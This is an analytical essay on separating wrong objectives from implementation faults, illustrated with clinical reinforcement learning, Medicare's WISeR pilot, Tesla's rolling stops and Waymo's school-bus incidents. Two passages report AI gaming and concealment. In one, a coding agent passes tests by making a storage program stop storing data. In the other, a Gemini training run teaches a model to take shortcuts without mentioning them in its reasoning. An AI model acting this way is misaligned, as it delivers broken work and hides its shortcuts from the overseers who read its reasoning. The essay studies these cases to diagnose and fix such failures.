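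A variation on the maze shows how goal misgeneralisation differs from a lack of skill. Suppose a more capable learner can see the whole grid, including a flag on the goal, and the flag stays in the bottom right corner throughout training. "Go to the flag" and "go to the bottom right corner" earn the same reward in every episode, so the training gives no reason to learn one instead of the other. If someone then moves the flag, the learner may still navigate around the walls and pits, but go to the empty corner. A learner that got lost in the new grid would lack the skill to navigate it.

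Whether the reward was correct depends on how the designers wrote it. If they gave +10 for reaching the flag, the reward was right and the policy misgeneralised. If they instead gave +10 for reaching the bottom right square, because the flag stood there during training, the objective was wrong from the start and no training episode could have revealed the error. The reviewer therefore has to score the behaviour again in the new situation rather than rely on training scores.

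*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists unexpected generalisation and poorly specified objectives as separate sources of dangerous behaviour. They also need different remedies. More training on the same grids would not help a learner that had fixed on the corner, but moving the flag during training probably would. A hospital that trains a policy on old records cannot vary its patients this way, but it can look for records from other hospitals or restrict the policy to patients like those in the training records.

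The word "goal" fits some policies better than others. The AI Clinician is a table with one recommendation for each state, so it is hard to say that it pursues a goal. If it failed in a new hospital, the difference between the patients there and those in the records would be enough to explain the failure. It is more useful to say that a policy has a wrong goal when it adapts its actions to unfamiliar circumstances and keeps steering towards the same wrong result.

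### Verification, validation and two standards for cars

Engineers have long distinguished *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether a system built to that specification does what people need. Testing code on hand-calculated cases is verification, while comparing the written objective with what doctors want is part of validation.

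A system can pass every test of its implementation and still fail badly at what its designers wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that was asked to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. The agent made the program six times faster by having it stop storing the data. The program still passed every correctness test because the test data were predictable and it could regenerate each value when a test requested it.

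Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps here. The requirements differed from what people want, because nobody had written down that a storage program must keep what its users give it. The assumed conditions also differed from the real ones, because the test data was predictable in a way that real data is not. More realistic tests would have exposed the trick without adding the missing requirement. A mathematical proof that the program met its requirements under the assumed conditions would have closed neither gap.

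For a policy learned offline, the patient records supply the assumed conditions, so a fault in the data can be a fault in either the specification or the implementation. Verification should find an error where the processing code departs from its written description. But if the records never showed what the nurse actually gave, the policy will have learned about treatments that patients did not receive, even if the processing code is correct.

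Krentsel and colleagues also distinguish an ordinary bug from one that optimisation has selected. A timing error that the tests happen to miss is an ordinary bug. But if an agent removes the safeguards against timing errors because the program runs faster without them, optimising for speed has selected the error. A defect in the reward code therefore deserves particular suspicion, because a learner that maximises the reward will tend to find whatever behaviour the defect rewards.

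Car makers divide related questions between two international standards. Burton and McDermid (2023) explain in *Closing the gaps* that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, where a component develops a fault and engineers work out how it could spread and how to contain it. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, from "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or its implementation" or from foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera that cannot see well in low sun may be working exactly as it was built to.

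Because of the words "or its implementation", the standards do not divide failures into wrong objectives and faulty implementations. ISO 21448 seems to cover both a misspecified reward and a policy that performs poorly despite being trained on a sound reward. Under the standard, developers search for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and argue that those they have not found are rare enough, but it gives no guidance on what number counts as rare enough. Burton and McDermid add a further category, *systemic failure*, for harm from interactions between components, or between the system and its surroundings, including people.

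### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars using Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system, roll through junctions with stop signs on every side. Tesla described the function in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

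A car would roll through a junction only if seven conditions were all met. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. The system had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

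After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function. It estimated that all of them had the defect, since the defect was the designed behavior. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it, and Insurance Journal (2022) quoted its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that "there were no safety issues".

Verification would have found nothing wrong here, because the cars did what the specification required. The regulator objected to the objective itself. This was not an ordinary specification gap, however, because Tesla's designers wanted the behaviour and the drivers had switched it on. If the intended goal is whatever designers and users want, the specification matched it closely. The disagreement was about whether other people, such as the regulator and everyone else at the junction, should have a say in the goal, and comparing code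 with documents could not settle that.

The rolling stop was apparently an explicit rule, so Tesla could switch it off. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 vehicles with the same driver-assistance system, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to come to a complete stop. Part of the old function may have survived, or a learned component may have picked up the habit from human drivers, many of whom roll through stop signs, and the behaviour would look the same either way.

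### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

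Even if a prediction was right and the car really was in the way, the car should have stayed where it was. The software had ranked clearing the road above waiting for the bus, and Waymo's remedy reversed that ranking. On this account, the objective was already wrong before August, and the older predictions had hidden the error, much as a weak learner can hide a flawed reward. One could also blame the predictions, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to go anywhere. The case also fits Burton and McDermid's idea of a systemic failure, because the trouble came from two parts of the software acting together.

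Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

The incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the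 bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

The corrected ranking could have worked perfectly and the car would still have driven on, because a person had given it false information. To a parent at the roadside, this would have looked like the old fault. The remedy might be to train the assistants, or to design the system so that a single answer cannot override flashing lights and an extended stop arm.

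In November 2026, the road safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, so most of the incidents could fall in the longer period afterwards even if the rate had dropped. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total count is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Whatever the rate, the investigators need to sort the later incidents by cause, because improving the ranking would not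 prevent incidents caused by an assistant's mistake.

### A penalty on the wrong text

A fault in the code can also change the objective. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model has taken a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

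Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

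If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. The penalty seems to have taught the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned much more than to avoid them.

In a comparable run, Google hid the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on even without a penalty.

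Google intended to penalize shortcuts equally whether or not the model mentioned them, but the training code gave higher scores to shortcuts the model didn't mention. The model learned only from the scores it received, so this implementation defect produced a result that looks exactly like that of a misspecified objective.

The checks can still distinguish a wrong objective from a faulty implementation here. The written objective gives no reward for silence, so it is not at fault on this point. The next step is to run the scoring program on two identical solutions, only one of which has an admission in its reasoning. If their scores differ, the code is at fault, and an engineer can correct it without anyone having to reconsider the goal. If the developers had penalised admissions on purpose, hoping to reduce cheating, the same difference in scores would have indicated a bad objective. Google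 cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

### When data and code are part of the specification

One might object that the distinction applies only to an older kind of software, where designers specify the behaviour they want and then build it. Designers of learned systems choose data, a training method and a reward, which together determine the behaviour. If the data help to define the task, it seems arbitrary to call one flaw a bad objective and another bad data.

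The AI Clinician lends some support to this objection. Excluding patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment determined whose deaths would count against a treatment, even though it looks like data cleaning. Dropping rare transitions limited which treatments the policy could recommend. Neither choice appears in the reward. The distinction between a wrong objective and a faulty implementation is even less clear when developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, because a careless rating is both a data error and part of what the model learns to aim for. The model's written instructions are another kind of specification and can also have gaps.

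All this makes it harder to classify some faults, but the classification remains useful because different faults call for different repairs by different people.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The bad behaviour scores at least as well as the intended one under the written objective | Rewrite the objective | People with authority over the goal, such as clinicians and patients |
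| Faulty code | The program's scores differ from hand calculations | Correct the code and retrain | Software engineers |
| Misleading data | The training table differs from the charts, or the charts from what happened | Correct the processing or collect better records | Data engineers, with staff who know how the records came about |
| Incomplete optimisation | A policy with a higher score exists and behaves well | Train for longer or explore more | Machine learning engineers |
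| Goal misgeneralisation | The policy behaves well in familiar situations and skilfully pursues something else in new ones | Train on more varied situations or narrow the permitted use | Machine learning engineers and whoever decides where to use the system |

An engineer who finds that a program has swapped survival and death can correct it the same day, but should not decide how many days in intensive care are worth a small increase in the chance of survival. If a hospital treats that question as technical, someone without the authority to answer it will probably do so anyway by choosing a number in the code.

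Telling a wrong objective from a faulty implementation depends on a written record of what people decided. Komorowski and colleagues stated which patients they had excluded and why, so a programmer can check whether the code excludes those patients, and a doctor can argue that it should not. Without that record, a reviewer who noticed the missing patients could not tell whether someone had left them out on purpose.

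## Clinical objectives that leave out part of the goal

Komorowski and colleagues' reward counted only survival at 90 days. A patient who walks out of hospital after four days and one who leaves dependent on dialysis both earn +100 if both are alive at 90 days. Survival may be a sensible objective, but it leaves out other things that patients and doctors care about.

### Survival as the only reward

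A reward based only on survival leaves out the burden of treatment. Two plans with the same chance of survival score the same, even if one uses much more fluid and higher doses of vasopressor. The reward also leaves out lasting organ damage and the patient's wishes. Some people would refuse months on a ventilator for a small chance of living, but their survival earns the same reward as anyone else's.

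The reward is also *sparse*, because up to 18 treatment decisions share a single reward at the end. Developers often respond with *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, tested this using records of 21,189 intensive care stays. Their first policy received +1 when a patient was discharged and −1 when a patient died. For the second, they trained a separate model to predict risk of death and added a reward every four hours equal to the fall in that risk.

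The second policy recommended an average of 419 millilitres of fluid per four hours, down from 485. It also recommended vasopressors less often for patients with sepsis, although it recommended higher doses slightly more often for those not in shock. The first policy rated 69.9% of the clinicians' actions as clearly worse than its own choice, and the second rated 64.0% that way. Closer agreement with clinicians does not show that the second policy is better, because clinicians also aim for short-term improvement, which the new reward encourages.

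It is a little surprising that the policy changed at all. If m is the predicted risk, the added rewards over a stay are

(m₀ − m₁) + (m₁ − m₂) + … = m₀ − m_last

because everything in between cancels. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the quantity being tracked returns to the same value at the end of every episode. Here it does not, because the final step into discharge or death earns no shaping reward. Without discounting, a survivor whose risk starts at 0.40 scores 1.30 if the last reading is 0.10, and 1.15 if it is 0.25. The shaped reward therefore prefers survivors who leave in better condition, as judged by a model that relies most on consciousness and on blood tests such as bilirubin and lactate.

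When a reward has several parts, someone has to weight them. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies to adjust ventilators for patients with COVID-19, using data from 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive care units. The interim rewards measured how well the lungs exchanged gas. The final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. The researchers varied the relative weight of the interim and final rewards from 0.25 to 8, and also scored each policy with the weights it had not been trained on.

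Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those turned out to be suboptimal when the researchers changed the reward weights. A policy that passes this check depends less on one arbitrary number, but it could still be flawed if every version of the reward leaves out the same part of the goal. For example, Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to measure quality of life but had too little information from after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care instead. No choice of weights would show whether a patient who left intensive care quickly had a poor quality of life afterward.

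### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places in these programmes are limited, and many organisations have used software to decide who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital. The software scored patients by their predicted medical costs, which stood in for need, and those with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

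The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared, which raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

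The researchers then kept the same data but changed the *label*, the quantity the software learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they also tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The original software had worked as designed, and the fix was to change its objective. The new label is still a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor also have fewer recorded diagnoses.

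The patient records date from 2013 to 2015, so the figures describe one product at that time. A federal anti-discrimination rule issued in 2024 required American providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for such inputs would have missed this software, which did not use race and was biased because of what it predicted.

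### A horizon that hides benefit

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the British transplant authority, began to offer many livers from deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how long a patient would live with a transplant and without one, but counts only the next five years. If S₁(t) and S₀(t) are the chances of being alive at time t with and without the transplant, the benefit is

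B = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

An example with invented numbers shows what the limit does.

| Patient | Years alive out of the next five, without and with a transplant | Benefit within five years | Remaining life, without and with a transplant | Lifetime benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 3.2 and 4.6 | 1.4 | 4 and 27 | 23 |
| Aged 62 | 2.2 and 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 and 13 | 10.5 |

Under the score, the liver would go to the older patient, although the younger one stands to gain more than twice as many years. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their score, and most of their gain would come after the fifth year, which the score does not count. The ranking would be the same even if every prediction were perfectly accurate.

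In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia and colleagues modelled the score using patients from the Scottish transplant unit. They describe a shift of livers from younger to older patients after the score came into use, along with fewer short-term deaths among waiting patients and more even death rates across ages. NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme mainly by arguing that fewer people die on the waiting list.

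That is a real benefit, but it does not answer the objection, because deaths on the waiting list fall within the short period the score already favours. There are reasonable arguments for a limit, since predictions twenty years ahead are much less reliable and a lifetime score could leave people in their sixties with little chance of a liver. Balancing those claims is a question of fairness between patients, and the choice of five years settled much of it.

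### Savings as an incentive

Sometimes the doubtful objective belongs to an institution and may not be in the software. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began WISeR, a six-year pilot in six states. Doctors there must request approval before giving certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have the claim reviewed before payment. Private companies use artificial intelligence to help review the requests. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, said when announcing the pilot that it would help patients avoid unnecessary care and protect taxpayers' money.

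The agency pays the companies a share of the savings. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company may earn a payment when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's existing coverage criteria. The calculation starts from average regional spending on the treatment and applies a discount for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, a payment rate, and an adjustment for quality. In an example in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), if Medicare used to refuse 3% of claims for a treatment, the savings shrink by 3%. The agency had amended the payment method by late December 2025, according to the version history in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), so the current terms differ in part from the original ones.

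Suppose average spending is $2,000 and the payment rate is 10% (an invented figure). With the 3% discount and full marks for quality, the company earns $194 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. It also earns $194 for a wrong refusal if nobody contests it and no audit finds it. If the doctor resubmits the request successfully or the claim wins on appeal, the company loses the payment and pays for the extra reviews. The financial incentive to refuse wrongly is therefore strongest where patients and doctors are most likely to give up.

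CMS argues that its safeguards discourage inappropriate refusals. A licensed clinician must review each one, doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the agency audits decisions and can cut payments or remove a company. CMS also points out that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for providing too many services. An earlier approval scheme for non-emergency ambulance journeys reduced spending, and its evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

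Some lawmakers say the payment method creates incentives to deny care, according to *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Hospital Review). Doctors and patients have complained of red tape, and *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that some called the trial "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. According to the group's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients.

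The agency itself challenged four of the six companies in the first three months, according to letters described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The agency told another that its pattern of denials raised questions. Most of the documented trouble looks like a rushed start, and Hanson points out that the agency's letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. Late decision letters also harm patients, but they are poor evidence that the companies refused care for money.

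The evidence that the pilot changed how much care people received is stronger. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% in the first six months, and the other targeted treatments by about 20%. Use of treatments that the agency had planned to include but then left out did not fall, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula does not distinguish between the two either, except through the reviewers' own decisions and whatever audits and appeals catch.

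None of this shows what the software optimises. CMS pays a company, and the published terms do not specify what its models must learn. A company could train a model purely to predict whether a request meets the coverage criteria, and the savings incentive could still affect patients through how the company uses the model. If the company automatically approves requests when the predicted probability is above 60%, few will go to a human reviewer who might refuse them. If it sets the threshold at 95%, many more will. The model is identical in both cases, so examining its training objective would not reveal a problem.

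A developer can also build the institution's reward into the model. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy for managing chronic illnesses such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Its reward depends on how quickly patients reach their targets, and the developers calibrated it to another Medicare payment scheme, which pays for similar results. They say the scheme gives the reward "external validity", but a payment scheme shows only what the payer has agreed to pay for. A blood pressure below 130/80 is usually good for a patient, but rewarding speed could lead the policy to treat some patients more heavily than they can tolerate. Singh and colleagues do adjust their diabetes target for frailty and the risk of low blood sugar. So far they have tested the policy only on synthetic patients.

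### Learning the reward from clinicians

Each of these objectives is based on a quantity that was easy to measure. The main alternative is to infer the reward from clinicians' judgements about which patients did well. Asking doctors to compare thousands of cases would be expensive, but they already write an account of each hospital stay. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from those accounts.

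The study started with 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, each with a discharge summary. A language model read each summary and graded the stay from 1 to 5. Grade 1 means the patient died after a sudden collapse, and grade 2 means the patient died after a long or unavoidable decline. Grade 3 means the patient survived with a poor outcome, such as new and lasting dependence on dialysis. Grade 4 means a partial recovery, and grade 5 a good one. The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis.

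Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The language model's grade exactly matched a clinician's 72% of the time, and two clinicians' grades matched each other 74% of the time. For relevance, these rates were lower, at 49% and 52%.

The grades then became preferences. When one stay had a higher grade than another, the researchers treated it as the preferred one. A neural network assigned a reward to every four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the doses given, and the rewards for a stay added up to a total R. The method assumes that the probability of preferring stay i to stay j is

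P(i over j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusted the network until the preferred stays had higher totals, by a margin that grew with the difference in grade. Each pair's weight was the difference in grade multiplied by both relevance scores. A grade 5 stay with relevance 0.9 and a grade 2 stay with relevance 0.8 have a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. A pair graded 4 and 3, each with relevance 0.5, has a weight of 0.25.

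Finally, the researchers scaled the rewards to between −1 and 1 and trained a treatment policy on them offline. They used the same algorithm to train other policies on three more conventional rewards: survival alone, survival combined with organ failure and blood lactate, and survival combined with an early warning score based on vital signs.

To compare the policies, they measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from what a policy recommended, and adjusted for age, other illnesses and how ill the patient was at the start. The table shows how outcomes differed when treatment was one standard deviation further from the policy's recommendation.

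| Outcome | Reward from narratives | Survival only | Organ failure and lactate | Early warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 1.65 | × 1.36 |
| Days alive without organ support, out of seven | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 |
| Fluid given per four hours (millilitres) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +32 |

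By this measure, the reward from narratives did about as well as the survival reward on deaths and better on recovery. In 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, the order was the same, but the advantage in days without organ support was smaller (0.59 against 0.52) and could be due to chance.

The results on fluid are weaker than they look. The policy recommended little treatment for less severely ill patients, so those whose treatment differed most from the recommendation were largely those who had received a lot. Some of them received a lot because they got worse after the first measurements, and the adjustment does not account for that later decline. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations and do not claim that following the policy would improve recovery.

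The learned reward also correlated more strongly than the survival reward with where patients went after hospital (0.59 against 0.41). Some of this is expected, because the reward was learned from grades that depended partly on whether patients went home. The summary given to the language model included the destination, and the model had instructions on how to interpret it.

Those instructions are also a specification. Somebody decided that new, lasting dialysis and a move to hospice care should both usually mean grade 3, so a patient who chose hospice and received the care they wanted would rank below one who went home with serious limitations. The clinicians' agreement with the language model shows that both apply the scale in much the same way, but not that patients would accept it.

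The summaries reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. The treating team usually writes the summary after the outcome is known, and may describe a treatment as successful because the patient recovered. If doctors in one hospital regard heavy use of fluid as good care, their summaries will probably describe it that way, and the learned reward will score it highly. The doctors' judgement still sets the standard, even though the method doesn't directly copy what they did. A single grade for the whole stay also doesn't show which dose on which night helped, so the network must estimate this from patterns across patients, and it may attribute to the treatment harm that the illness caused.

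The relevance score gives less weight to uninformative summaries, which makes sense if gaps in documentation are random. But if doctors write less about patients who speak another language or have no family at the bedside, those patients have less influence on what the reward treats as a good outcome. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may inherit biases in documentation, and that requiring a discharge summary favours well-documented stays. The cost-based software had a similar problem, because patients who received less care appeared to need less.

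## Data-processing errors that change what a policy learns

A well-chosen reward does not correct for training records that put events in the wrong order. The algorithm learns from a table with one row for each patient and time step, so researchers must decide which measurements and treatments belong in the same row. They have often got this wrong, which is the best-documented implementation error in clinical reinforcement learning.

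### A drug paired with its own effect

Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most learning algorithms expect decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore usually divide each stay into windows of equal length and summarise each one, a step called *binning*. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to healthcare and found that 43 used binned data. Sepsis studies mostly use four-hour windows, following the AI Clinician.

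Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 mmHg at 08:30. A nurse starts a vasopressor at 09:00, and the pressure rises to 64 at 09:30, 70 at 10:00, 76 at 11:00 and 78 at 11:45. The average for the window from 08:00 to 12:00 is 69, a little above the common target of 65. If a row of the table takes both its state and its action from this window, it shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure was nearly normal.

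This is *temporal misalignment*. The state should contain what the doctor knew before acting, but here it also contains the result of the action.

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm this can do. Of 300 patients, 100 have normal blood pressure all morning, receive no vasopressor, and have a 5% risk of death. The other 200 have low pressure and are equally ill. Doctors give half of them a vasopressor. Pressure returns to normal in 80% of those who receive the drug and 40% of those who don't. The risk of death is 20% for patients whose pressure recovers and 50% for those whose pressure stays low.

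The drug therefore lowers mortality from 38% to 26% among patients with low pressure. The table compares deaths under two ways of building the state.

| Patients grouped by | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure before treatment | 26 of 100 (26%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Low pressure in the same window as treatment | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Near-normal pressure in the same window as treatment | 16 of 80 (20%) | 13 of 140 (9%) |

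With the misaligned states, the drug seems useless for patients with low pressure and harmful for the rest. The drug worked by raising blood pressure, so its benefit disappears when the comparison is between patients whose pressure ended up the same. The last row also mixes patients who needed a drug to reach normal pressure with patients who were never in danger.

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2025) described this misalignment in a workshop paper, *Off by a beat*. In an article of the same name in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026), Tang and colleagues found it in about 80% of published studies, including their own. It led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states. The share of patients affected could differ, since some states are much more common than others.

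In the invented example, misalignment makes vasopressors look worse than they are, so it would make a policy less likely to recommend them. The example therefore doesn't explain the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors. Real records contain dozens of variables and repeated doses, so the direction of the error is much harder to predict.

### Why a test set does not reveal the error

Researchers normally train the policy on some patients and test it on others. This guards against a policy that has memorised its training data, but not against misaligned data, because the same program processes both sets of records. In a new group of 300 similar patients, the misaligned table would again show no benefit from the drug, so a policy that withheld the drug would look sensible.

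The error matters at the bedside because the later readings do not exist yet. At 08:30, the policy receives a pressure of 55 and applies what it learned from patients with low pressure. In its training table, those patients' pressure stayed low for most of four hours, in many cases despite treatment, and the current patient may be nothing like them.

Checking the reward by hand would not reveal the error either, because every survivor would still receive the correct return. Only a comparison with the original charts would reveal it.

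### The correction and its side effect

The usual correction pairs each state with the treatment in the following window. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write it out formally. If the windows begin at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, then

state sₖ uses measurements up to tₖ₊₁, and action aₖ is the treatment from tₖ₊₁ to tₖ₊₂

In the first example, the state for the vasopressor now comes from measurements up to 08:00, and the action is the treatment given between 08:00 and 12:00. The state therefore can't include readings taken after the drug started. Newer work also pairs states and actions this way. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), for example, the actions are doses for the next four-hour interval.

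But the state no longer contains the 08:30 reading of 55 that prompted the doctor to give the drug. If the patient's pressure had been normal until 08:00, the table shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal pressure, followed by a window that includes a low reading. The drug appears to have come before the problem it was meant to treat, an error Frost and colleagues call *causal inversion*.

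In the invented example, the correction works if the 200 patients already had low pressure before 08:00. It then gives the right comparison, 26% mortality with the drug against 38% without it. If their pressure fell only at 08:30, all 300 patients have the same normal state, and mortality is 26% with the drug and 21.5% without it. The corrected comparison is still misleading in this case, because the untreated group includes the 100 patients who stayed well.

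Frost and colleagues measured how often the order reverses, using records of 12,238 intensive care patients in Boston who were on insulin drips. They looked for a high glucose reading followed by an increase in insulin, or a low reading followed by a reduction or a stop. The median delay before staff changed the insulin was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Over 70% of these pairs fell within a single window, so the corrected pairing would treat the reading as a result of the insulin change it had prompted.

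The share is so high because a four-hour window is much longer than the gap between a reading and the response. If the two are 14 minutes apart, at a random point in the day, they have a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window and a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window. Shorter windows reduce the problem, but only windows shorter than the staff's reaction time would eliminate it.

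Averaging also loses information. A dangerously low glucose reading of 3.2 millimoles per litre and a later one of 9.4 average to 6.3, which looks healthy. Averaging also turns several insulin changes in one window into a single dose that nobody chose. Frost and colleagues found both problems in the Boston records.

Schulam and Saria (2018) gave an early warning of this problem in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, published the same year that the AI Clinician appeared. They simulated a system in which actions were more likely when recent readings were low. They averaged the readings over windows of 1, 10, 20 or 25 time steps, but kept the exact timing of every action. With the two widest windows, the fitted models learned the opposite of one of the action's true effects. The bias disappeared when the actions did not depend on the readings, but doctors'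 treatment decisions nearly always depend on them.

### The simulated insulin trial

Reversed rows in a table do not necessarily ruin a policy. To see what they do in practice, Frost and colleagues used a type 1 diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies before human trials. With it, they could train policies on records and then test them.

The simulator had 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The records came from the decisions of a policy trained by trial and error, which stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. The time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. The researchers prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the original timing, one treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and two used windows of two and four hours with the corrected pairing.

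They trained three algorithms on each version of the data, running each combination 50 times with different random choices. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on them while staying close to the recorded data. The reward was higher for healthy glucose levels and included a large penalty if glucose became so extreme that the simulation had to stop.

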